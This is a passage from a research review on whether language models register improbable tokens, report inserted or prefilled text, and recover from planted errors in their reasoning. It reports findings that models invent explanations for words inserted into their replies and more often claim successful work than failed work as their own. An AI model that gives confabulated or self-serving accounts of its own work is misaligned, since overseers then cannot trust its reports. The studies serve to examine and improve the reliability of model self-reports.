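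The equation also predicts that entropy should fall as the text grows when the temperature is low, because the sampled tokens are less surprising, on average, than the model's unmodified distribution implies, and that it should rise when the temperature is high. The researchers found this pattern in the base model, using twenty continuations of web text at each temperature, and entropy stayed roughly flat at T = 1. The rise at high temperature comes from a feedback loop in which surprising tokens flatten the next distribution, which then yields more surprising tokens. The fall at low temperature could also come from repetition, which is common in text sampled at low temperatures and which a model predicts with great confidence.

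### Steering along surprisal and along entropy

Substituting a token changes both the word and its surprisal. A sentence may have more possible continuations after *built* than after *were*, so the entropy of the next-token prediction could rise even in a network that doesn't represent surprisal. To separate the two effects, Asvin G. and Lindsey kept the text fixed and changed the hidden states.

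Each surprisal bin had a steering vector, which ran from the overall mean to the bin's centroid. Half of this vector was added to the hidden states in layers 0 to 39. Steering towards a high-surprisal bin raised the entropy of the next distribution, and steering towards a low-surprisal bin lowered it. The change in entropy was roughly as large, in nats, as the range of surprisal across the bins. Since the words stayed the same, properties of a particular word can't explain the effect. The vectors may still contain more than surprisal, because the averages also include anything that usually accompanies a surprising token.

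Steering along the entropy curve had almost no effect. The centroids covered next-token entropies from 0 to 0.93 nats, so steering along a direction that fully controlled entropy should have moved it by about 0.93 nats. It moved by 0.04 nats in eight chat contexts and 0.06 in eight web passages. The settings differed from those in the surprisal test, as the researchers added 1.5 times the vector and steered only layers 4 to 20. But the push in each layer, relative to the vector, was three times as large as in that test, so weak steering is unlikely to explain the result.

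Researchers could read both quantities from the same layer, but only one had much influence on the next prediction, which is important for anyone using probes to find out what a model registers. Other methods do find uncertainty directions that influence the model's output. *U-Space* (2026) sorted uncertainty into four categories, including ambiguity, and found that steering along the ambiguity direction during a passage of reasoning made the model less confident in that passage.

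### Why entropy is low on a model's own text

The response to surprisal helps explain a larger effect, which was the starting point of the study by Asvin G. and Lindsey. They had five chat models answer the same twenty open-ended questions, such as what causes earthquakes, then measured each model's next-token entropy as it read the answers of all five. Each model's entropy was lowest on its own answers. This was also true when every model had to write as a pirate, so the effect does not depend on the usual tone of an assistant.

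Part of the gap follows from how surprisal is calculated. Suppose a model gives 90% to one word and 10% to another. Its entropy is 0.33 nats, and if it samples the word itself, its average surprisal is also 0.33 nats. If another author uses each word half the time, the model's average surprisal is 1.20 nats. Text by other authors therefore tends to contain more excess surprisal, and when the slope a is positive, each surprising token raises the entropy of the next prediction. The intercept does not distinguish between authors, but it could explain why Llama's entropy was lower when the text was in the assistant's turn than in the user's.

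Asvin G. and Lindsey report in their abstract that a model's entropy on its own text is a third to a quarter of its value on other text, but the size of this gap depends on the model. In a comparison across model sizes, the gap was essentially absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and was 0.1 to 0.4 nats in those with about 70 billion.

Training also matters. The base version of Llama read all the answers with nearly the same entropy, but the answers labelled as its own were not strictly on-policy because they came from the instruct version. The tests with OLMo-3 are cleaner because each version read text it had generated itself. OLMo-3 is a 32-billion-parameter model whose developers released intermediate versions. Its base version showed essentially no gap in entropy. After fine-tuning on example answers, a gap appeared, but only when the text was in the assistant's turn. Preference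 training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, extended the gap to text in the user's turn and text without any chat format. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers then widened it.

Surprisal at the previous token can't be the whole explanation. The base version of Llama responded to surprisal with about the same slope, so the slope alone does not produce a gap. A model may also recognise its own style, or compare the text with what it was about to write. In one test of the latter, the researchers asked the instruct model to think of a food and started its answer with *Haggis is*. They compared this with the same opening after a request to describe haggis. Entropy was higher when the opening did not match the request, and so it was for all eight pairs of prompts, such as a sport and hockey. (One sentence of the paper gives the opposite direction,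 but its abstract and figure caption agree on this one.)

That test averaged over tokens 6 to 300, so the effect of a few unexpected words can show up over a fairly long stretch, though it may have been concentrated near the beginning. The two requests themselves also differ, and in the base model the difference went the other way. Most importantly, someone else had inserted the opening text, and it changed the subject of the whole answer, which a single improbable sampled token seldom does.

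### From raised uncertainty to correction

Entropy can rise after an error without the model repairing it. After *water*, a flatter distribution might give more probability to *or rather*, which would begin a correction. It might also give more to *droplets*, *vapour* and *molecules*, which all continue the error, or to the tail, which makes another bad draw more likely. Entropy alone can't distinguish these cases. The substitution experiment measured only the entropy one step later, not which tokens gained probability or whether the text recovered.

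Nor does the response separate harmless tokens from harmful ones, since the equation predicts the same next entropy after *sunshine* as after *water*.

Asvin G. and Lindsey list further limits. They ran several of the experiments only on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, and the models they compared were well behind the best available in 2026. They used simple questions as prompts and did not test agents, whose context alternates between their own text and tool output. It is still unknown how the network gets from a representation of surprisal to a flatter distribution.

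The confidence a model states as it works is no better a guide to errors. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) reports that the confidence models stated during their reasoning rarely reflected a mistake. The models did respond when the researchers inserted a statement of uncertainty, so their difficulty was in noticing the error rather than in acting on doubt once the text expressed it.

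### Hidden states and the likely outcome of a text

To correct a text, a model needs information about whether the text is heading for a bad result, which is different from whether the last token was improbable. Two studies looked for the first kind of information in hidden states.

In *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025) studied Llama-3.2 3B Instruct, a small chat model, on multiple-choice and maths questions that it answered inconsistently. They first estimated the outcome distribution at each token of a solution, which is the probability of each final answer if the model continues from there. They used Forking Paths Analysis, a method from *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) that resamples many continuations at every token.

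In the main example, a shop sells a book for 27.50 at a profit of 10%, and the task is to find the percentage profit or loss at a price of 25.75. The book cost 25.00, so the answer is a profit of 3%. The model calculated the cost correctly but then wrote "Now, we can calculate the loss". At the word *loss*, token 114 of the solution, the outcome distribution shifted from the correct answer to a loss of 3%, which the model gave as its answer.

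Zur and colleagues then tried to steer the model back to the correct answer. They averaged the hidden states of 500 solutions that had reached it, subtracted the average of 500 that had not, and added the difference to the hidden states from a chosen token onwards. They sampled ten continuations from each starting point and counted how many more reached the correct answer than without steering. Steering worked fairly well when it started before the token *loss*, but its success rate dropped to nearly zero after that token. Across the tokens of this solution, steering success correlated with the probability that the model would reach the correct answer unaided (R = 0.57, with both on a logarithmic scale). The average correlation over four examples was 0.64.

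The sudden drop is discouraging for recovery. Steering could change the answer before the word appeared but could hardly change it afterwards, presumably because the model then continued from what the text already contained. But steering is an outside intervention, and Zur and colleagues did not test whether the model would go back and change its answer without it. A model trained to check its work might behave differently.

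A second experiment tested whether hidden states contain the outcome distribution itself. On ten algebra problems, Zur and colleagues trained linear probes, which are weighted sums of activations, to predict this distribution from one hidden state. They measured error by Kullback–Leibler divergence, where zero is a perfect prediction. Probes on Llama's own hidden states reached 0.11, compared with 0.19 for probes on the hidden states of a different model, Gemma-2 2B, that read the same text. Always predicting the most common answer gave 0.85. Most of the information was therefore available to any capable model reading the text, and the smaller remainder may be specific to the model that wrote it. The test was also fairly easy, because the researchers evaluated the probes on held-out token positions, and neighbouring positions in a solution usually have similar outcome distributions.

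The harmful token *loss* was probably not improbable. The captions for three of the four examples describe the solutions as greedy, meaning that the model always took its most probable token. If the book problem was also solved greedily, *loss* was the most probable token at that point, and random sampling did not cause the mistake.

Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, looked for a more general signal. In reinforcement learning, the value of a situation is the reward an agent can expect from there on. To find a counterpart in Qwen3-8B, they had Claude Opus 4.6 write 300 conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as including a dash, and receives +1 or −1 after each attempt. In the first paragraph after the player works out the rule, they averaged Qwen's hidden states over the tokens after the dash and subtracted the average over the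 tokens before it. The difference is the value axis, and a text scores high on it if its hidden states point in that direction.

On 25 new rules, the axis separated tokens before and after the rule was satisfied with an AUROC above 0.95. AUROC is the probability that a random token from the later group scores higher than a random one from the earlier group, so chance is 0.5. Position may explain some of this separation, because the later group always comes later in the paragraph, but it can't easily explain the results on other tasks. When Qwen judged its own answers to competition maths problems, the score just before each judgement separated confident from unconfident judgements with an AUROC above 0.75.

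Jiang and colleagues examined the link to backtracking in 4,550 solutions to 455 such problems. They counted a solution as backtracking if it contained a phrase from a list that includes *Wait*, *Actually* and *Let me recheck*, and 1,584 solutions did. On average, these solutions scored lower on the value axis than the others, and the score dropped sharply just before the phrase. The model predicts *Wait* from the hidden state just before it, so the drop could partly reflect the coming word and not an assessment of the preceding text. Steering provides better evidence, because pushing the hidden states towards low value made more solutions backtrack and pushing them towards high value made fewer do so.

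A test on computer programs is more relevant to bad tokens. The researchers took 225 correct programs, altered them in several ways, presented each version as Qwen's own answer and measured the score after the alteration. Correct programs scored higher on average. The gap was largest for programs with shuffled lines, at 1.05 standard deviations, followed by 0.69 for programs whose variable names had become single letters. It was smaller for logical bugs and syntax errors. Renaming variables doesn't break a program, so the axis responded more to a harmless change than to these real mistakes, and it may partly measure how unusual the text is.

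A single word can shift the score for reasons unrelated to correctness. Jiang and colleagues trained 50 copies of Qwen to prefer an arbitrary word, such as *vase*, when choosing from a list. The preferred word scored highest in 36.2% of trials, up from 21%. When these models had to use their preferred word in the names in a program, they wrote fewer comments, as they also did when steered towards high value.

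Neither study isolates the effect of a token's improbability. Zur and colleagues tracked shifts in the likely answer regardless of the probability of the token that caused them. Jiang and colleagues did not relate the score to the surprisal of individual tokens, and they inserted the damaged programs rather than having the model sample them. Each study's main results also come from a single small model. To fill this gap, researchers could combine the value axis with the substitution experiment. They would append tokens of different ranks to the same context and check whether the score falls after all improbable tokens or only after those that lead to a wrong answer.

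Later work on larger models suggests that backtracking depends on a model's confidence in its answer rather than on token-level uncertainty. Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, studied three reasoning models with 32 billion parameters. These models write long deliberations in which they propose an answer, go back to check it and propose it again. At each proposal, the researchers had the model rate its confidence from 0 to 9, and they computed the difference between the average hidden states for high and low ratings. Using this difference to steer the model toward low confidence raised the probability that the next word would be *Wait*, *But* or similar by 0.36 to 0.42, depending on the model. Steering toward high confidence lowered it by 0.22 to 0.34. The entropy of the sentence containing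 the proposal had no significant relationship with whether the model went on or stopped.

Backtracking of this kind is also a poor measure of repair, because most of the checking corrected nothing. Cheng and colleagues counted about eight proposals per deliberation on average, but between 84% and 89% of deliberations contained only one distinct answer. When they steered the models towards confidence, starting at a proposal midway through a deliberation, the models made about four fewer further proposals and wrote about 1,300 fewer tokens, with little loss of accuracy.

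## Asking the model: reports about inserted text and about its own errors

A signal in a model's hidden states may not show up in what the model says about its own text, so researchers have tested this by asking models directly. In three studies, researchers inserted text into models' answers and asked the models whether someone else had put it there. In a fourth, researchers studied mistakes that the models had sampled themselves, and asked the models whether a step they had just written was right. The models' answers were much less reliable in the fourth study than in the other three.

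### One out-of-place word

Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, gave Anthropic's Claude models a sentence, such as *The painting hung crookedly on the wall*, and asked which word came to mind. He filled in the model's reply himself with a random word, such as *bread*. Text inserted this way is called a prefill. He then asked whether the model had meant to say that word or had said it by accident. The models typically answered, correctly, that it was an accident.

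Anyone who read the exchange could give the same answer, because *bread* has nothing to do with a crooked painting. To test whether the models relied on anything besides the text, Lindsey changed their activations but not the text. He recorded the activations just before a model's reply to *Tell me about bread* and subtracted the average for 100 other words to get a vector for *bread*. He added this vector to the hidden states at the tokens of the sentence about the painting, as if the model had already been thinking of bread when it read them. Across 50 random pairs of sentence and word, this made Claude Opus 4.1 disown the inserted word significantly less often.

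Lindsey used the vector of an unrelated word as a second baseline, so a general disturbance of the activations can't account for the result. Adding the matching vector to the later question instead of the sentence had no similar effect, so activating the word's concept when the model answers isn't enough to produce the result. Lindsey also checked that the model could still copy out the sentence, to test whether the injection had overwritten the model's representation of it.

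He concludes that some models, particularly Opus 4 and 4.1, judge a word partly by comparing it with what they had predicted, rather than only by rereading the sentence and working out from scratch which replies were likely. He suggests that attention heads make this comparison by matching the word in the reply against the prediction stored at earlier positions, which the key-value cache makes possible.

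The layers at which injection works suggest that the stored prediction is only partly computed. In a related test, Lindsey injected the vector about two-thirds of the way through Opus 4.1 and let the model answer freely, and it could name the injected word as the one that came to mind. An injection at that depth did not make the model accept the same word as a prefill, which required an injection slightly past the halfway point. If acceptance depended on the final probability of *bread*, the later injection should have worked too. The result makes more sense if the check uses the middle layers, since an injection affects only its own layer and those after it. This also fits the fact that attention cannot access the final probabilities.

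The evidence is weaker for the other models. Lindsey reports each model's largest drop across all layers and five injection strengths. With 50 pairs per setting, a rate near 50% has a standard error of 7 percentage points, so chance alone would produce some drop in at least one of the many settings. He partly offsets this by measuring the drop from the lower of his two baselines. He used only one wording of the question, and he warns that models never encounter injected activations in training.

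The experimenter supplied every word in question, so the results don't show how often a model would disown a word it had chosen itself if a user suggested that it might be an accident. The reasons the models gave were also unreliable. When Opus 4.1 accepted an inserted word, it made up an explanation for why the word had come to mind, and in the *bread* example it then backed away from that explanation. A model's verdict can therefore depend on real internal evidence even when its explanation is invented.

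### Replacing the request after the answer

Asvin G. and Lindsey asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct a similar question in the cache experiment introduced earlier. In the system prompt, they told the model there was a 50% chance researchers had written the beginning of its answer. They asked it to answer the request, look for signs of interference such as an abrupt change of style, and end with a verdict. The prefills were openings like those in their entropy test, such as *Haggis is* after a vague request to think of a food. They took these from the model's greedy answers to specific requests, such as to describe haggis, so the prefills were in the model's own style.

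The researchers focused on five topics where prefills of 4 to 15 tokens reliably triggered detection. The model gave the verdict *prefilled* a probability between 0.56 and 0.99 on these topics. When the researchers replaced the vague request's cache entries with those of the matching specific request, the probability fell below 0.01 on four topics and to 0.16 on the fifth, chemical elements.

When the answer had no prefill and the model had chosen its own topic, the same replacement produced the false reports of interference described earlier. For each of the eight topics, at least one starting point for the replacement produced these reports, but starting at the first generated token did so for only five.

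The replacement worked even when the model had finished its answer and was about to analyse it. The researchers did not change the keys and values already cached for the answer itself. The model therefore compared the answer with the stored request only when it had to report, not while it was writing. In ordinary use nobody asks for such a report, so the comparison may never take place, even if the cache contains everything needed for it.

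The suppressed detections also fit the earlier finding that the replacement's effect on the verdict lies outside the surprisal and entropy directions. When the replacement came after the answer, the hidden states at *Haggis is* kept any trace of surprisal they had, but the model stopped reporting a prefill. This model therefore seems to use different mechanisms to register a surprising token and to report an insertion. However, the researchers defined the surprisal directions by averaging hidden states, which could miss a signal in some other form.

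The cache test result also has a simpler explanation than a stored intention. Replacing the keys and values changes any plan the model had made, but it also changes the information about the request available to later positions. If the request now appears to be about haggis and the answer is about pizza, the mismatch is a reason to doubt the answer, even without a record of what the model had intended. This objection applies less to Lindsey's experiment with single words, because the model could still copy out the original sentence in that experiment.

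Llama's written analysis does not reliably identify the cause of its verdict either. In one transcript, Llama supported a correct report of a prefill by calling the first sentence "a bit more poetic than my usual tone". The system prompt had told it to look for such differences. But when the researchers replaced the cache, the verdict could flip even though the answer and its style stayed the same.

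### Flagging a prefill and reverting from it

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested longer insertions and measured what models reported and what they did. They needed text that a model would not have written but had no reason to refuse, so they used trivial preferences, such as indie over blockbuster games. Of 1,527 questions, they kept those on which a model chose the same option in all seven wordings, leaving 652 for Claude Opus 4.5. They inserted text arguing for the other option into the model's reasoning, the first 25 words or so of its answer, or a complete earlier reply.

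After the model had continued from the inserted text, the researchers asked it whether someone had tampered with any of its earlier text, and allowed only an immediate answer of *me* or *not me*. Opus 4.5 did best on tampered reasoning, with a balanced accuracy of 67.6%. Balanced accuracy averages the share of insertions that a model flags and the share of untouched texts that it correctly accepts, so guessing gives 50%. Since Opus flagged none of the untouched texts, 67.6% means it caught about 35% of the insertions. It caught only 9% of inserted earlier replies.

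A flag from Opus was therefore trustworthy, but the absence of one was only weak evidence that the reasoning was untouched. Other models raised more false flags or missed more insertions. Gemini 3 Flash flagged 7.9% of untouched reasoning, and four of the eight models tested hardly flagged anything.

Opus moved away from the inserted preference more often than it reported an insertion. After tampered reasoning, 48.6% of its answers did not follow the inserted position, usually because Opus returned to its normal choice. Across all models, insertion locations and directions of argument, the correlation between detection accuracy and reversion rate was only 0.08.

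This correlation compares average rates across models and conditions. Those with better detection did not have noticeably more reversion, but the two could still be linked within individual answers. For Opus on tampered reasoning, 25% of answers reverted without a flag and 11% had a flag but did not revert. Together with the overall rates, these figures imply that about 24% did both. Opus reverted in roughly two-thirds of the cases it later flagged, compared with fewer than two-fifths of the others. The direction of this link is unclear because the question came after the continuation, so a visible change of mind in the text may have prompted the flag.

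Flagging and reverting also responded to different cues. Each model wrote the insertions for its own test, and other models then rephrased them without changing the argument. For Opus, rephrasing multiplied the odds of a flag by 4.7, which would raise a 10% chance to 34%, but it had almost no effect on reversion. Compared with text that supported Opus's usual preference, text that opposed it multiplied the odds that the answer would depart from the inserted position by 32, but the odds of a flag by only 1.8. Much of the reversion could therefore come from a stable preference, without Opus recognizing that the text was foreign.

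The wording of the question made a large difference. With the strongest prompting that Wang and colleagues tried, Opus 4.5 flagged 95% of tampered reasoning. In a separate test of 14 models, they replaced one assistant turn in ordinary conversations. When asked about the replacement, Opus 4.6 distinguished replaced turns from original ones with an AUROC of 0.80, where chance is 0.5. When asked only to continue the conversation, the models almost never mentioned the replacement, and only Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever did.

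Detection also depended on the prompt when Lindsey injected concepts without any prefill. When the prompt explained the injections, Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials. When it only asked whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 answers suggested detection. Both results fit the cache experiment, in which the model made the comparison when it had to give a verdict.

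The quality of a text can also affect whether a model reports having written it. On transcripts of software-repair tasks, Wang and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 and the Gemini models were more likely to claim successful work as their own than failed work. A model that denies writing a mistake may therefore be responding to the mistake, with no information about where the text came from. Some apparent detection came from hidden formatting tags that the testing software had left in messages from GPT-5.2. Opus 4.5 cited these tags as evidence, and removing them substantially changed the results.

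### Stated confidence at a model's own errors

The insertions in these studies came from experimenters. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens*, Theron (2026) examined mistakes that four open models with 7 to 15 billion parameters made on their own. Each model attempted each of 400 or 550 grade-school and competition maths problems eight times. After every step, it had to give one percentage for its confidence in that step and another for its confidence that everything so far was correct.

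Theron kept the problems that a model solved in 15% to 85% of its usable attempts. Claude Opus 5.5, which could see the reference solution but not the stated percentages, then located the first wrong step in each solution. On a benchmark with known errors, it had found the exact step 85% of the time. This yielded 2,017 solutions containing an error.

The models' confidence hardly changed in response to these errors. The table gives the average confidence they stated in the first wrong step. It also gives the AUROC for how well their confidence in the solution so far separated sound from faulty solutions at the same step number. The last four columns come from an experiment, described below, in which Theron inserted false confidence statements.

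| Model | Confidence in the wrong step | AUROC | Correct answers after a wrong step, 95% inserted | Same, 10% inserted | Correct answers after a sound step, 95% inserted | Same, 10% inserted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.3% | 0.537 | 21.2% | 27.5% | 92.6% | 89.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.6% | 0.561 | 10.6% | 20.8% | 81.8% | 68.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 99.3% | 0.525 | 4.7% | 8.4% | 69.7% | 62.1% |
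| Phi-4 | 99.9% | 0.500 | 2.0% | 24.5% | 93.8% | 75.7% |

Llama did slightly better than the others, but a drop of ten points or more accompanied only 8.7% of its errors, and also 4.1% of comparable correct steps. The models did not treat the percentages strictly as probabilities. They gave nearly the same number for the whole solution as for the latest step, but a solver who is 95% sure of each of five steps, given that the earlier ones are right, should be only 77% sure that all five are right.

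To test whether expressed doubt would help, Theron cut solutions off just after the wrong step, replaced the stated confidence percentages and let the model continue. With the original percentages, the models reached the correct answer in 21% (Qwen), 13% (Llama), 7% (Mistral) and 3% (Phi-4) of continuations. All four models answered correctly more often after an inserted confidence of 10% than after an inserted 95%, although neither number indicated what was wrong. When Theron also added an instruction to re-examine earlier steps whenever confidence in the solution fell below 50%, the success rate after an inserted 10% rose to about 38% for Qwen and Phi-4 and 32.5% for Llama, but only to 9.4% for Mistral.

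The models responded to false doubt as readily as to justified doubt. Inserting a confidence rating of 10% after sound steps lowered the share of correct final answers in every model. With the instruction to re-examine, Llama's share fell from 76.2% to 53.4%, and 91.7% of its continuations showed signs of backtracking.

These gains and losses determine how accurate an error detector would have to be. Suppose that a share π of the steps it flags are really wrong. If inserted doubt gains Δₑ percentage points after wrong steps and costs Δₛ after sound ones, it helps on average only when πΔₑ > (1 − π)Δₛ, which means

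π > Δₛ/(Δₑ + Δₛ)

For Llama without the extra instruction, the gain is 10.2 points and the loss is 13.0, so at least 56% of the flags must be right. Across the four models and two sets of instructions, this threshold ranged from 20.5% to 81.4%. A scheme that inserts doubt after every improbable token would fall short of all these thresholds if only one in ten of those tokens were a mistake.

Theron does not establish why the stated confidence is so uninformative. The models may be unable to recognise the error, or they may favour a step because they have just written it. Their hidden states may also contain signals of the error that the printed percentage does not reflect, which would be consistent with other researchers' findings. Showing a model its own solution in a fresh prompt and asking whether the last step is right would help separate these explanations, but Theron did not run this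 control. If the model found the error there, the problem would lie in judging a step while writing it. His results may not extend to much larger models or to those trained for long reasoning.

### From these tests to one sampled token

These results don't directly show whether a model would report an unlucky *water* in the rainbow sentence. Lindsey's single words are the closest in length, but a random noun in reply to an unrelated sentence is usually far less likely than an ordinary bad draw. It is also the entire reply, so no other text distracts from it. The words *Haggis is* are only slightly longer, but they set the subject of everything that follows.

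Longer insertions offer more evidence, even if no token in them stands out. If a 40-token passage has an average excess surprisal of 0.5 nats per token, the total is 20 nats, compared with 6.8 for *water*. A model could therefore detect the passage from many slight mismatches and still miss a single improbable token sampled from its own distribution. When another model has rephrased the passage, the unfamiliar style is a further clue, which a single sampled token usually lacks.

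Asking a model whether someone inserted a token is also a poor way to detect one that was sampled by bad luck. The model could register *water* as highly improbable and still correctly answer that nobody had tampered with the text. It would be better to ask whether the text contains a word that doesn't belong there.

The errors Theron studied avoid this problem because they came from the models themselves, but they weren't necessarily improbable. He sampled at a temperature of 0.7 with a top-p of 0.95, which would have excluded *water*. Chance still played a part, because he kept only problems that the same model sometimes solved and sometimes failed. The difference between two such attempts came from the sampler's draws, but it may have built up over several draws, none of them improbable. Theron did not compare stated confidence with token probabilities, so his data don't yet show which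 errors began with an unlikely token.

### An experiment on natural draws

A more direct test would begin with text that a model had sampled at temperature 1 without truncation, with a record of every token's surprisal and the entropy of its distribution. Researchers would then sort draws by whether they were improbable and whether they were mistakes. Examples from earlier sections illustrate the four combinations:

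| | Probable draw | Improbable draw |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | *light* in the rainbow sentence | *sunshine* in the rainbow sentence |
| Mistake | *Sydney* as the capital of Australia | *water* in the rainbow sentence |

Either *light* or *sunshine* can follow the same words and leave the definition true. If the model reported a slip more often after *sunshine*, the cause would be either the word's lower probability or its slightly different meaning. Averaging over many such pairs would cancel out the differences in meaning. Mistakes are harder to match, because a probable mistake and an improbable one rarely occur at the same place. Researchers could instead look for two answers that make the same false claim, one where the model was likely to make it and one where it sampled the claim despite its low probability.

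For each case, researchers would stop the text at several distances after the token, perhaps 1, 20 and 200 tokens. They would then ask the model, in separate copies, whether the text contains a mistake and whether it contains an unintended word. In another copy, the model would continue without a question, to show whether it corrects itself unprompted. Comparing the distances would show how long the model can still report the slip, if it can at all.

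A second model of similar ability should read the same text and answer the same questions. If the second model did just as well, the first model's reports would be no evidence that it has access to its own earlier predictions. This comparison follows a definition by Song and colleagues, which Lindsey discusses. Under that definition, a self-report is introspective only if it is more reliable than what an outsider could find out with the same amount of computation or less.

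The experiment could be small. If a model reported slips after 2% of ordinary draws and 10% of improbable mistakes, about 140 cases of each would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If one token in a thousand is improbable and one in twenty of those is a mistake, collecting 140 improbable mistakes would take 2.8 million tokens, which is practical with a small open model.

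Researchers could collect examples of the rarer categories faster by choosing tokens from the model's distribution themselves, as Asvin G. and Lindsey did to measure changes in entropy. This is a fair substitute for natural draws as long as the sampler could have drawn the chosen token. Researchers would still need natural draws to learn how often each combination occurs.

The four studies do not make this comparison, but Theron's published data would allow part of it. He released the solutions with their stated confidences, and points out that token probabilities were available without extra computation. Other researchers could calculate the surprisal of the tokens in each wrong step, then check whether the models stated lower confidence or recovered more often when the error began with a less likely token. Because his sampler had already removed the most improbable tokens, researchers could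 conclude little about those tokens from a negative result.

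## Planting errors: does the continuation correct them or follow them?

Researchers can study how a model continues after an error by waiting for one to occur, but most plant one themselves. They write a wrong token, step or passage into the model's own turn as a prefill, let the model continue, and compare its final answers with those from undisturbed runs. If a model normally solves 90% of a set of problems but only 60% after a planted error, the error has reduced the number of correct answers by a third.

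### What the method isolates and what it confounds

With a planted error, researchers know where the text went wrong. They can sample many continuations from that point, move the same error to an earlier position, or give it to another model. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, thought that studying mistakes models make unaided would be closer to everyday use. They planted errors instead because it is hard to detect, or even define, where a line of reasoning goes wrong. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, gives a second reason. A model may fail to correct its own mistake because it doesn't know the right answer, and planting an error on a question the model can answer rules this out.

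Planting errors has the same drawbacks here as in the tests of self-report. The model might never have sampled the planted error, and another author's style may itself prompt the model to check the text. A long planted text also gives the model a line of thought to continue, unlike a single unlucky token.

Measured recovery also depends on the choice of problems. In one test, *Off-Trajectory Reasoning* (2025) inserts a distraction between 0% and 80% of the way through the original reasoning, using 200 questions that all 15 of its models answered correctly in eight out of eight attempts. A model that solves a problem this reliably has a good chance of solving it again after an interruption, so such tests probably overestimate recovery on problems near the limit of a model's ability.

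### Foreign thoughts and single wrong steps

Yang and colleagues mainly studied five reasoning models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, which DeepSeek had fine-tuned on the reasoning of its larger model R1. The researchers began each deliberation with one of four kinds of unhelpful thought:

- rambling without any content, such as "Let me break this down step by step" followed by no steps;
- reasoning about an unrelated question;
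- reasoning about a slightly altered question, for example one that asks for *p*(6) of a polynomial instead of *p*(8);
- a wrong solution to the right question, which they had sampled at temperature 1 from a 1.5-billion-parameter model of the same family.

In the first test, the models read these thoughts and judged whether each was helpful. Most models recognised rambling and unrelated reasoning with high accuracy, and larger models did better. Wrong solutions were much harder to recognise. The models were less accurate at judging them than at solving the same questions from scratch.

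Models could recognise a thought as unhelpful and still fail to recover from it. Every model averaged more than 70% correct without interference. All four kinds of planted thought lowered this accuracy, in the worst case by 92% of its original value. When the researchers planted only the first tenth of an unrelated thought, the smallest model was 1.3 times as accurate as the largest, and two other model families showed a similar trend. Larger models tended more strongly to follow the planted text.

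Yang and colleagues read 30 of the 70-billion-parameter model's failures on these short unrelated thoughts. In 28 of them, the model continued with the unrelated topic. It re-evaluated at least once in 29 of the 30, but only to check a detail of the wrong problem, without returning to the right one. Counting phrases such as *Wait* would therefore have overstated how often it repaired its reasoning.

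von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, came to a much more favourable result. They took nine open reasoning models' own correct solutions to 600 competition problems and cut each solution at five points, from 10% to 90% of its length. At each cut they made one of seven changes. Some inserted a wrong step, a false mathematical fact or a paragraph from Wikipedia, and others were harmless, such as a correct step by another model. The model then continued eight times, and the researchers counted it as robust if at least five continuations reached the right answer.

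In most cases robustness was close to 100%. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, was the least robust. Early changes did more harm than late ones. Two of the strongest models stayed above 99% even after five wrong steps separated by some of their own reasoning.

The two studies differ in how much correct text surrounded the error and in how difficult the problems were for the models. von Recum and colleagues changed one step in the model's own correct work. In the study by Yang and colleagues, all the preceding deliberation came from elsewhere, and when it was a full wrong solution, it had already reached a wrong answer. von Recum and colleagues kept only problems that all nine models had solved, while Yang and colleagues could plant wrong solutions only where the 1.5-billion-parameter model had failed at least once. An unlucky token in the middle of a sound solution to a manageable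 problem is closer in both respects to the setup used by von Recum and colleagues, the more favourable of the two.

But some of the planted errors may not have been errors. One problem asks for a two-digit number that becomes 12 less than nine times its original value when a 5 is placed in front of it. The paper's example of a wrong step sets 500 plus the original number equal to 12 less than nine times the original, which is correct (the answer is 64). A language model wrote these steps, and if many of them were right, the recovery rate after wrong steps is too high. Models did about equally well after false facts, though, and the paper's example of a false fact is false.

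Von Recum and colleagues also had one model continue another's disrupted reasoning. QwQ-32B, one of the strongest models, was robust on 97.1% of problems when continuing the 1.5-billion-parameter model's text and on 99.3% when continuing its own. The smaller model was robust on 67.1% when continuing QwQ-32B's text and on 65.3% when continuing its own. Recovery therefore depended mainly on the continuing model's ability, and whether it had written the earlier text made little difference.

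### One changed digit

Cui, Hooi and colleagues (2025), in *Process or Result?*, made much smaller changes. DeepSeek-R1 had correctly multiplied 38,697,082 by 4,133,991 to get 159,973,388,714,262. The researchers changed the result in its reasoning to 159,973,389,714,262 but left the steps of the calculation intact. When they asked the question again with this reasoning attached, R1 adopted the false product.

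They scored such outcomes with a compromising rate, r = D/(2D − A), where D is the number of changed digits and A is how many of those changes reappear in the model's answer. With one changed digit, r is 1 if the model adopts it and 0.5 if it doesn't. On six word problems with one changed digit each, DeepSeek-R1, Kimi k1.5 and Doubao averaged 1.00, OpenAI's o1 averaged 0.67, and o3-mini averaged 0.50.

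Warnings helped only some models. Warning R1 that the reasoning contained errors it should ignore lowered its rate to 0.83. The rate fell to 0.50 only when the researchers also wrote the start of R1's new output to force it to reconsider. The same warning left Kimi and Doubao at 1.00 and raised o3-mini's rate to 0.75. In pure arithmetic, the models generally resisted better when more digits were wrong, perhaps because the result was then further from the correct answer.

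A single false digit after correct steps closely resembles an unlucky draw, but Cui and colleagues put the reasoning in the user's prompt, under the words "Below is your previous thought", so the models were not continuing their own turn. All the models received reasoning written by R1. A wrong digit in the middle of a 15-digit product may not have been improbable, since it may look as plausible as the right one until the model redoes the calculation. The comparison between models is also rough, because it used only six word problems.

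### Histories with many errors

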